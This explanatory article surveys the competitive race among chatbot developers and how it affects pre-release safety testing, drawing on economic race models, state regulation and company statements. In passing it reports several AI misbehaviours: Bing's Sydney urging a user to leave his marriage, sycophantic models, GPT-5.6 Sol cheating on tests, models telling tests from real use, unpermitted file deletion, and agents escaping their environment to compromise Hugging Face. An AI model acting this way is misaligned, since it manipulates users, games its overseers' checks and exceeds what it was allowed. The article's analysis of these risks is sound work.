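# The chatbot race and safety: competition, shorter testing and human-like design

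## How chatbots became a race, and how they are tested before release

A chatbot is a computer program that converses in ordinary language. Since late 2022, a small group of companies has competed to release chatbots that can do more and that talk more like people. Critics have made two complaints about this competition since the first months of 2023. They argue that it cuts into pre-release testing, the checks for dangerous abilities and harmful behaviour that a developer runs before the public can use a model. They also argue that it leads companies to make chatbots more like people than is good for users and society.

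### ChatGPT, Bing and Bard

OpenAI, then a San Francisco start-up working with Microsoft, released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The company offered it as a free "research preview" to get feedback and learn about its strengths and weaknesses (OpenAI, 2022). Iterative deployment is now the name for releasing models early and in steps, so that problems show up in use and developers can fix them. Within a few months, ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users.

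The larger companies had been more cautious. Google announced a similar chatbot, Meena, in 2020 and then held it back as too risky. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023), six current and former Google and Meta employees described pressure to move faster after ChatGPT's release. Google had issued a "code red" over AI products and proposed a "green lane" to shorten its reviews of potential harms.

Microsoft presented a chatbot inside its Bing search engine on 7 February 2023, the same week that Google announced its own, Bard. In an interview quoted by Fortune (2023), Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google, "I want people to know that we made them dance." An advertisement for Bard contained a factual error, and Google's parent company, Alphabet, lost $100 billion in market value in a day (Olson, 2023, *Google's AI new chatbot made a $100B mistake in a demo ad*). It is hard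 to say how much of the fall came from the error and how much from fear of Microsoft. Google employees complained on an internal forum that the announcement was "rushed" and "botched", according to BGR's *Google's Own Employees Think Bard, Its ChatGPT Competitor, Is Being 'Rushed'*.

*In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Communications Today, gives the fullest account of what happened inside the two companies. It draws on internal documents and accounts from 15 current and former employees. In an email seen by the newspaper, the Microsoft executive Sam Schillace called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about things the company could fix later. At Google, two reviewers recommended in March that the company block Bard's release. Two people familiar with the process said that Jen Gennai, who directed the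 reviewers' group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai disputed this. She said that reviewers were not supposed to judge whether Bard should go ahead, because it was an experiment, and that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and added risks to the document. Google released Bard to some users on 21 March and said it had kept the release limited because of its internal debates.

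Gennai's team had also written that users could become emotionally attached to the chatbots and get hurt, and Microsoft's ethics team had written that people might mistake a chatbot that uses "I" and emojis for a human.

In *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, the New York Times columnist Roose (2023) described a long exchange in which Bing's chatbot, under the name Sydney, wrote messages declaring love for him. Further messages said he was unhappy in his marriage and urged him to leave it to be with Sydney. Other early testers reported arguments and threats.

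Microsoft attributed the problem mostly to long conversations. In sessions of 15 or more questions, according to Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, the model could lose track of which question it was answering, and it tended to mirror the tone of the user's messages. The company added that "this can't be done solely in the lab". A few days later Microsoft capped conversations at five exchanges per session and 50 per day, saying that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Most people never had sessions long enough to reveal the fault, which is one reason a short test could miss it, but the audience was so large that even a small share of it was a lot of people.

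### Who competes now, and for what

The contest is now mainly over frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic (which makes Claude) and Google (which makes Gemini). SpaceXAI (Grok) and Meta (Muse Spark) were "just months behind the frontier" in July 2026, according to *AISN #77*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group. Chinese challengers include Moonshot AI and DeepSeek.

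OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. In October, Rijo's (2026) *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* reported that Google's Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, 350 million more than a year earlier. The two figures are not directly comparable because a monthly count includes people who open an app once and do not return for weeks. Audience size also does not depend only on model quality. When Gemini reached 1 billion monthly users in August, Google's new flagship model was overdue and rivals had released several models that observers considered stronger, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Google's Gemini AI assistant reaches one billion users*.

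AI companies compete for more than users. The same newspaper described computer code as the most lucrative area of the business, and a chatbot's charm matters little there. Investors have put in very large sums. Anthropic raised about $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Companies also compete for researchers. Alphabet's shares fell in June 2026 after prominent scientists announced moves to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Governments treat the leading models as a matter of national standing. When the US government cleared an Anthropic model for release that month, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the work would "strengthen America's leadership in AI".

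### More capable and more human-like

Companies can improve a chatbot by making it more capable or more human-like. A more capable chatbot solves harder problems, such as finding a flaw in a large program. Human-like design makes a chatbot seem like a person through choices such as a name, a voice, warmth, memory and small talk. These choices encourage users to attribute human traits to the machine, which is called anthropomorphism. Companion chatbots, which companies offer as a friend, partner or confidant, depend on anthropomorphism, while a coding agent that works alone for hours hardly needs it. Some features make a chatbot both more capable and more human-like. Memory, for example, makes an assistant more useful at work and also more like someone who knows you.

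The two improvements call for different tests. To find out whether a model can help with a cyberattack, a tester can give it a simulated network to attack and see how far it gets. This tests the model alone, so it needs no ordinary users. The possible harms of human-like design include effects on people that develop over weeks or months. One is emotional dependence, a craving for or reliance on a chatbot that harms the rest of a person's life. Detecting it requires real users, long conversations and preferably a comparison group, so an afternoon of questioning the model isn't enough.

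Some warning signs do show up earlier. Testers can check for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of the truth or the users' interests. For example, they can ask a model to judge a weak essay and see whether its verdict improves when they claim to have written it. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024, became the best-known case of a sycophantic model.

Companies measure and try to raise engagement, which is how much and how often people use a product. Flattery and attachment can also raise engagement, so high engagement may hide a problem. Microsoft's post about Bing's first week is an early example. It reported "healthy engagement" with the chat feature and mentioned a few two-hour sessions approvingly, but it also admitted that the model went wrong in long sessions.

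### From training to release

Each developer follows a slightly different procedure, but the main steps are similar. OpenAI's GPT-5.6, released in the summer of 2026, went through most of these steps publicly.

In the first step, training, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of it. In later rounds, the developer adjusts the model to follow instructions and answer in a particular manner. Much of a chatbot's apparent personality comes from these later rounds, but the developer does not write the resulting behaviour line by line. "You're sort of growing it," Alex Mallen of the research group Redwood Research says in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. Testing matters so much because the developer has to discover what the model will do.

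Internal tests come next, though many begin during training. Staff measure what the model can do in areas such as biology and hacking, and compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published rules on which risks it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Staff also test the model's behaviour by watching how it carries out a task.

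Models also undergo red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully to find its weaknesses. Many red teamers look for jailbreaks, which are inputs that get around a model's safeguards. People and, increasingly, other models do this work. In July 2026, OpenAI announced GPT-Red, a model it had trained to find jailbreaks.

A developer may then let outside evaluators test the model. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, found jailbreaks that unlocked GPT-5.6's hacking abilities "within hours", and OpenAI said it dealt with them before the public release. The Center for AI Safety reported that METR, an American nonprofit, gave software tasks to the strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found that it cheated more often than any other public model had in the same test environment. Such testing depends on the developer's cooperation and on the time available,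 which some testers say has become shorter.

It also depends on the model behaving the same way in a test as in use. Bengio and colleagues warn that this is now less safe to assume, because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests.

The company then decides whether to release the model. Outside evaluators can report worrying results, but they can't block a release. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reported that in April 2026 the UK institute judged GPT-5.5 the best model in the world on individual hacking tasks. OpenAI made a version available to the general public, relying on safeguards to block the most dangerous uses. Anthropic had held back Mythos, a model of similar ability.

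The US government has since intervened in model releases. On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released its Fable 5 model, a government directive barred non-US citizens from using it because a jailbreak had exposed its hacking abilities. Anthropic could not tell which users were US citizens, so it suspended everyone's access until 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners on 26 June and opened it to the public on 9 July. Both companies complied and asked for a standard procedure to replace case-by-case intervention.

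Developers usually release a model with a system card, a document describing how they tested it and what they found. Monitoring continues once people are using the product. For instance, several GPT-5.6 users reported that the model had deleted files without permission, and an OpenAI employee answered that such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations. Microsoft's 2023 cap on Bing conversations was a fix made after release.

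### What is voluntary and what the law requires

As of December 2026, no US federal law requires a company to test a chatbot before release, but states have begun to regulate developers. California's SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

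| Step | Position under SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Training | No permission needed |
| Internal tests | A large developer must publish a safety framework for catastrophic risks and follow it |
| Red teaming | No separate duty |
| Outside evaluators | No minimum, but a large developer must disclose how far they took part |
| Decision to release | The company's own |
| System card | Required at or before release, as a "transparency report"; a large developer must summarise its risk assessments |
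| Monitoring in use | The developer must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The law therefore requires large developers to keep their own promises but lets them choose what to promise. It sets no minimum testing time, and a developer may weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued in July 2026 that SpaceXAI may have broken the law by releasing Grok 4.5 without a transparency report.

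New York amended its RAISE Act in March 2026 to bring it close to California's law, according to the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Illinois went further in July, adopting the first state law to require yearly independent audits of frontier developers' safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois' Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). The European Union's AI Act is stricter about testing. It requires companies that offer the most powerful general-purpose models there to evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, or red teaming.

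SB 53 deals almost entirely with capability. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. A chatbot that made many users emotionally dependent would not meet that definition, and a developer could fully comply with SB 53 without testing for emotional dependence.

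## The case that racing makes chatbots less safe

Developers largely decide for themselves how long to test a chatbot. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written while all three authors were at OpenAI, explains why competition could lead companies to spend less on safety than they themselves would like. According to the paper, a careful company needs staff and money for the tests. It may lose the advantages of coming first, such as customers who find it a nuisance to switch later, or early access to scarce researchers and data. It may also have to limit a profitable product or abandon it.

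### Why companies might all cut testing together

A company has reasons to make its products safe even if it has no competitors. Customers avoid products they know are dangerous, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues argue that all of these pressures are weaker for AI. Customers cannot judge the safety of a complex AI model, just as passengers cannot judge the software that flies their plane, so they don't know which product is worth paying more for. Developers can be overconfident about their own systems. Regulators need a detailed understanding of the technology, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can often move to another.

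Much of the harm also falls on people who never bought the product. If a criminal uses a chatbot to break into a hospital's computers, the patients suffer and the developer may pay nothing. Economists call this a negative externality, and they expect companies, even a monopoly, to spend too little on preventing it.

Competition gives companies a reason to cut safety testing. Suppose two companies each plan eight weeks of testing. One cuts its tests to four weeks so that it can release first, and the other, expecting this, does the same. Both release a month earlier with a riskier product, and neither has gained on the other. But neither wants to go back to eight weeks alone, because that would give the other a month's lead.

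This is a collective action problem, in which everyone would be better off cooperating but each expects to do better by not cooperating. A company can get caught in one if it wants to win and expects its rivals to cut corners, even if it is neither careless nor greedy. Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but they call this a worst case and do not find it plausible. They also warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling.

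Competition doesn't always harm the public. A price war is also a collective action problem for companies, but their customers get lower prices. Drug companies gain a lot from reaching the market early, yet they do not race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure have raised "the bottom" to a level most people accept. Their argument is therefore about competition where the minimum safety standard is too low. That minimum is still low for chatbots. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that most risk management in the industry was voluntary.

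Companies might try to agree to test for longer. One obstacle is antitrust law, which forbids competitors to collude against their customers. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter developers from cooperating, even where it would be legal. An agreement to pause development, for example, could look like an agreement to restrict output.

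### A mathematical model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute built a small mathematical model of a race to the bottom. They were writing nine years before ChatGPT and had in mind a race to build the first very powerful AI.

In one model of an AI race, each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so every precaution slows it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI. The project then succeeds with probability *s*, the winner's safety level, and otherwise ends in disaster.

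Each team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If *e* = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and let the leader be ahead by *D*. The leader chooses safety *s*. The rival has two options:

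- It can let the leader win. The leader succeeds with probability *s*, which is worth 1 − *e* to the rival, so the rival can expect *s*(1 − *e*).
- It can overtake. To do that it must make up the gap *D* by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *D*. It then wins, and can expect about *s* − *D*.

Overtaking is worthwhile if *s* − *D* is greater than *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > *D*/*e*. The leader's safety level can therefore be at most *D*/*e* without making overtaking worthwhile. If *D*/*e* is above 1, the leader can be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result, writing Δ for the lead.

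Suppose the lead is 0.2, enmity is 1, and the leader starts with a safety level of 0.5. The rival could win with a safety level just under 0.3, which would give it nearly a 30% chance of success. It expects nothing if the leader wins, so it would take that chance. The leader therefore has to keep cutting its own safety until it reaches 0.2. At that point the rival could only catch up by taking no precautions at all, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of disaster.

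If enmity is 0.5, the leader can set its safety level at 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The rival could still overtake by cutting its safety to 0.2, but its expected payoff would then be 0.2, the same as if it let the leader win (0.4 × 0.5). If enmity is 0.2 or less, the leader can take every precaution.

A bigger lead reduces the danger, as less enmity does. With a lead of 0.5 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. A race is most dangerous when it is close and the teams can't bear to lose to each other. Some evidence suggests that people behave this way too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), players tended to choose the unsafe option more often when they were behind.

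In this model, a disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone else. The teams cut safety because they would rather run that risk than let a rival succeed, not because someone else will bear the damage. Askell and colleagues' point about externalities is therefore a separate reason to expect too little safety, and a developer that escaped most of the damage would have even less reason to be careful.

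Armstrong and colleagues also asked how the number of teams and their knowledge of each other affect the risk. They drew each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. A high µ means that skill largely decides the race and that a team gains little by cutting corners. They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. With enmity at 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

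| What the teams know | Two teams, µ = 1 | Five teams, µ = 1 | Two teams, µ = 2 | Five teams, µ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams makes the race more dangerous in every row of the table, mainly because the leader's advantage shrinks. When µ = 1, the average gap between the best team and the second best is one third with two teams and one sixth with five. However, in a case the table doesn't cover, where teams know only their own capability and µ is high enough, adding teams lowers the risk. This is because only weak teams take risks, and a weak team rarely wins against many others.

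The race is safest when no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. With two teams and µ = 2, the danger is zero in that case and 42% when every team knows all the capabilities. A leader has a stronger reason to cut its precautions if it knows a rival is right behind it. When enmity and µ are both low, though, the race can be safer if teams know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own than if they know only their own.

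Chatbot developers know a lot about each other. Anyone can test a rival's released chatbot, and outsiders publish estimates of how many months one developer trails another. Unreleased chatbots are harder to judge, but the industry is still closer to the bottom row of the model's table than to the top one.

If its assumptions hold, the model is useful for identifying which changes would make a race safer or more dangerous. Its percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured the lead or the enmity between OpenAI and Google on a scale from 0 to 1, and there is no obvious way to do it.

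### Who holds this view now

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent survey of specialists on the subject. It is a Delphi study, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds. Between rounds, members see each other's anonymous answers and reasons and can revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025 and involved 272 experts from 37 countries, of whom 214 completed every round.

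The experts considered 24 risks from AI over the following five years, and each rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Saeri and colleagues turned the answers into an average severity between 1 and 5.

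"Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49, level with dangerous AI capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the ranking. The experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophic harm from competition by 2030 was 16.6% (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 7% if they took pragmatic and cost-effective measures. This was one of the largest drops for any risk. It may mean the experts thought racing was relatively easy to restrain, but Saeri and colleagues point out that a risk with a high starting figure also has more room to fall.

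The study shows that many specialists take racing seriously, but it can't show that racing has shortened the testing of any chatbot. The experts read a definition of competitive dynamics which already stated that racing increases the risk of releasing "unsafe and error-prone systems", so they were judging how bad the results would be, not whether competition has this effect. The definition also covered races between "state-like actors", which may have little to do with consumer products. Many panel members had volunteered, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than other experts do. Saeri and colleagues add that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than good forecasters do. When every expert chose three top concerns from the whole list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most popular.

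OpenAI itself raised this concern in its Charter, a 2018 statement of principles. It worried about the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AGI) "becoming a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. It also made an unusual promise to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project shared its values, cared about safety and came close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, a company that kept this promise would have almost no enmity towards such a rival, which would leave the leader free to be careful.

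OpenAI repeated the warning a year later in *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019). This summary of the paper by Askell and colleagues said that competitive pressures could cause companies to under-invest in safety.

More recently, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), listed five principles for the company in *Our principles*. They include neither the warning about a race nor the promise to stop competing. Altman wrote, however, that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". This commitment is looser because it names no trigger and doesn't oblige OpenAI to give up its own project. In November, OpenAI wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration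 of power. A company can believe this and still worry about a race, but the Charter's promise would have reduced competition at the point where OpenAI thought it most dangerous.

Some senior OpenAI staff still make the older argument. In September 2026 the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no developer had solved alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims that people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Curi, Mills and Fried (2026) reported this in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*. They also reported the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who accused both companies of racing towards superintelligence and said that neither was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon but said he believed the company was trying its best. People at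 both companies thus describe something close to a collective action problem, in which they consider the pace dangerous and want governments, rivals or outside bodies to restrain everyone at once.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, gave the opposite advice for a very similar reason, saying that the United States could not pause because China would not, and that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this view corresponds to an enmity close to 1. A government that holds it will accept considerable risk to stay ahead, and the model's results suggest that its rival will then do the same.

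There are reasons to be skeptical of companies' warnings. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a New York legislator, who said technology companies have a long history of saying one thing in public while paying lobbyists to do the opposite. A developer that blames the race for its decisions also makes them look less voluntary. Coxon's warning is harder to dismiss as public relations because he gave up a job over the issue.

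### How well the argument fits chatbots

Much of this case rests on theory, and its assumptions may not hold for chatbots. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence*, a literature review, found that writing on the subject was generally not well grounded in what social scientists know about collective action.

Armstrong and colleagues assume one race with one winner, but chatbot companies release new models every few months, and several of them have enormous audiences. Google let OpenAI go first and still built one of the largest audiences, so being late evidently hurt it much less than its "code red" would suggest.

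Askell and colleagues anticipated this objection. They accept that coming first may bring little advantage, because a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes, and they describe their paper as an analysis of more pessimistic scenarios. They also say that a race doesn't need a finishing line, because companies still have a reason to hurry if the gaps between them are small and leading is worth something. But a race that goes on for years gives companies more chances to cooperate than a single contest does, since a company that cuts corners this time will face the same rivals next time.

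A single winner is more plausible for AI that helps to build better AI, because a small lead could grow quickly and the others might never catch up. Curi and colleagues report that in September 2026 OpenAI said it had reached its goal of creating an "automated research intern". Pachocki and Coxon worry about the race to build such AI, which is much closer to what Armstrong and colleagues had in mind than the contest for chatbot users is. But the same companies run both races with the same frontier models, so pressure in one could easily affect testing in the other.

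A second assumption is that safety always slows a developer down. In the mathematical model, each unit of safety lowers the score by exactly one unit. Askell and colleagues assume only that money spent on safety adds less to speed than the same money spent elsewhere. Even this doesn't hold for every kind of safety work. A coding assistant that deletes its users' files is a bad product as well as an unsafe one, so the developer gains by fixing it. Developers can also run many tests during training, which takes staff and computing power but not necessarily extra time.

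Making human-like design safer may take little extra time. A developer can make a chatbot less flattering without delaying its release, for example, but it may lose engagement if users prefer a rival's more flattering chatbot. Askell and colleagues recognise this kind of trade-off and give the example of a self-driving car that is safer because its maker limits its speed. The same trap could then arise even if testing time were unaffected: each company would keep its chatbot more flattering than it would like because it expected the others to do so. Whether this happened would depend on how many users leave when a chatbot becomes less agreeable.

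In the model, a team also chooses its level of safety directly. A real developer has to test its chatbot to find out how safe it is. If it halves the tests on a harmless chatbot, the chatbot is still harmless, but the company has less reason to be confident about it. Cutting tests becomes dangerous when the chatbot has a fault that the missing tests would have found.

The assumption that harm falls on others is true of only some chatbot failures. Alphabet's shareholders lost money at once because of the error in the Bard advertisement, though the error explains only part of that day's fall in the share price. Microsoft had a strong reason to fix Bing's chatbot once newspapers published its strange messages. Faults that customers can see tend to hurt the developer, and some customers may choose a chatbot because it is safer.

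Other harms are much easier for a company to ignore. Someone who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot may keep using and paying for it, and nobody else may notice for months. The victims of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used. Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which AI systems improve quickly but evidence about their risks emerges slowly. The case that racing makes chatbots less safe is strongest for harms like these, where the developer benefits immediately from an early release and the damage appears later or elsewhere.

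Companies also sometimes slow down without waiting for their rivals. Anthropic held back Mythos in spring 2026. OpenAI paused parts of its frontier development that summer, after its agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These decisions fit the mathematical model, in which a team with a comfortable lead can be somewhat cautious, but they rule out the cruder claim that competition makes it impossible for any company to stop. OpenAI's pause came after another company had been harmed, so it is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would have given up as much time to prevent the incident.

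## The case that competition and early release can make chatbots safer

Companies that release chatbots early say that doing so is one of the ways they make them safe. Other defenders of the race argue that customers abandon unreliable products, or that a careful company that slowed down would lose influence to a careless one.

### Learning from real use

OpenAI wrote in *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", because it could not predict all the ways people would use or abuse its models. It therefore favoured iterative deployment, releasing each model to a steadily growing number of people. People used the models through OpenAI's own services, so the company could watch for misuse and act on it. OpenAI also argued that society needs time to adjust to AI, and that people can discuss a technology better once they have tried it.

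OpenAI explained this policy in *How we think about safety and alignment*. It once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, today's models are mainly a chance to practise, so developers should treat them with far more caution than their abilities call for, as OpenAI did with GPT-2, an early text generator that it at first declined to release. It now expects AGI to be one point in a series of gradually more useful models. In that case, developers can learn from each model how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

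Microsoft made the same argument about Bing. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," its vice president Yusuf Mehdi told Axios in February 2023, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Bing's first week partly supports him. Microsoft found that people were using the chat feature for "social entertainment", which it had not fully foreseen, and Roose's long exchange with Sydney had little to do with searching the web. By May, Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing critical to Bing's success and to its ability to give more people access.

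The NYU centre recommended instead that companies keep future products in the lab until they had fully tested them and made them safe. A company that followed this advice literally might never release anything, because some faults appear only in use. But a developer can learn from real use without exposing millions of people to a new model. Drug companies can't learn everything about a medicine in a laboratory either, so they first give it to small groups of volunteers who know the risks. They watch the volunteers closely and stop if something goes wrong.

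OpenAI did something similar in 2026, when it let some of its staff use a model that can work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the model misbehaved in ways the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access, turned the failures into new tests, improved the model and its monitoring, and restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". The episode is good evidence that no fixed set of tests is enough, but OpenAI found these faults without releasing the model to the public.

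But a small group will miss rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 100,000, a thousand testers who each hold ten conversations have, between them, only about a 10% chance of seeing it. Developers will find some faults only after a wide release. Such a release is easiest to defend when each fault does little damage and the developer can correct it quickly.

Early release is much harder to defend for a model like Astra. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI wrote that with the right tools and access, the model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. A developer can't find out by trial and error whether criminals will misuse such a model, because the first serious error could be a disaster. OpenAI accepts this in principle and has said it may limit riskier models to trusted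 users or controlled settings. The US government pushed it in that direction by limiting GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, as Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release*.

People also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting its own history in its account of iterative deployment. He argued that OpenAI's position subtly favours releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Harms that build up slowly, such as emotional dependence, will rarely produce such evidence before a release. Iterative deployment ought to be especially useful for studying these harms, but only if developers measure more than engagement.

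Iterative deployment also takes time. OpenAI cautions that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. A developer that releases its next model before it has studied the last one takes the risks of early release without learning much. Competition adds nothing to the argument for iterative deployment and may weaken it, because a monopoly could also release its models in steps and would have less reason to hurry.

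### Safety as a selling point

Chatbots sometimes invent facts, a fault known as hallucination that can be dangerous. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses this fault to explain how competition can encourage safety work. Hallucinations probably cause many small accidents, as when a company's chatbot tells customers about policies that don't exist. They also discourage banks and other cautious businesses from using AI for important work. A developer that solved the problem would win a great deal of business, so all developers have good reason to spend money on it. Trout expects them to have the same incentive to prevent other frequent accidents that cost customers money or put them off. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business, but this part of the argument gives insurers a smaller role.

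Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, studied a similar market mathematically. One provider, such as OpenAI, sells access to its model to several competing firms. Tsoy's example is travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot gives someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The provider first decides how much safety training to give the model. Each agency then negotiates a fee, can add more safety training, and decides how much to sell.

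In this model, an agency's cost for each unit it sells is *a* + *b*/*n*ᵝ, where *n* is the amount of safety training data behind its chatbot. The term *b*/*n*ᵝ is the cost of accidents, which falls as the agency adds data, and *a* is the cost that more safety data can't reduce. The exponent β determines how quickly extra data helps. If β = 0.5, four times the data halves the cost of accidents, so an agency that loses 10 cents per unit to accidents with 100 training examples would lose 5 cents with 400 and 2.5 cents with 1,600. The first 300 extra examples save 5 cents per unit and the next 1,200 save only 2.5, so at some point the agency stops adding more.

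Tsoy found that competing firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take customers from the others. Much of its gain is therefore its rivals' loss, which firms maximising their joint profit would take into account. With five firms, a β of 0.5 and products halfway between unrelated and identical, Tsoy's formulas give about 76% more safety training than the firms would choose if they maximised their joint profit, provided that competing firms still find it worthwhile to add training of their own.

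That may still be too little safety training for the public. In the same example, the firms do slightly less than would be best for themselves and their customers combined, and that comparison doesn't directly count the harm accidents do to customers. Adding competitors doesn't always help either. Going from two firms to five lowers the safety training behind each chatbot by about 22%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from having fewer accidents.

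The provider may invest too little in safety even to maximise the industry's profit. Its safety training benefits every firm that uses the model, but it pays the whole cost and recovers only part of the benefit through fees. In one example, the two sides have equal bargaining power, the firms pay a flat subscription, and 10,000 of the provider's general training examples are as useful to a firm as 100 of its own. If the firms still add some training themselves, the provider collects only a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit. Together, the firms would willingly pay for more, but they negotiate their fees separately, and those fees don't lead the provider to collect it. Tsoy calls this a collective action problem, like the one that Askell and colleagues described among developers.

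The encouraging result therefore applies to businesses that buy access to a model, not to providers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Tsoy also considered a market with several providers and concluded that competition between them would lower their fees but leave investment in safety unchanged. This gives little support to the idea that the race between developers makes their models safer. Developers also sell chatbots directly to the public, which Tsoy's model doesn't cover. In that market a developer is more like the travel agencies, since it can lose customers after an accident.

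Tsoy left out catastrophic risks and looked at smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training, such as toxic language or bad advice. Tsoy also assumed that an accident harms the firm, which may not be true of a fault that users enjoy, such as flattery.

Trout argues that competition stops encouraging safety work when accidents are rare, very large and uncertain. A company can't easily win customers by reducing a small chance of disaster, especially if most of the victims would be people who aren't its customers. Start-ups that must increase revenue quickly have little reason to spend money on a danger that may be years away. Competition can even reduce spending on research into such risks. The research costs about the same however many customers a company has, so a company with a small market share has fewer sales to pay for it, and rivals may copy the results.

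Trout supports this with a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts said safety research should get more or much more priority. When the question's examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, fewer people chose "much more". Trout infers that catastrophic risks in particular are neglected. That is plausible, but the survey measured opinions about priorities, not what companies spend.

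### Staying at the frontier

Anthropic has given the best-known reasons for a careful company to join the race. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), it argued that some serious safety problems may appear only in the most capable models, and that studying them requires an organisation that can work with such models and puts safety first. In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, it called its position a bet. If powerful AI is coming anyway, Anthropic would rather have safety-focused developers at the frontier than leave it to others.

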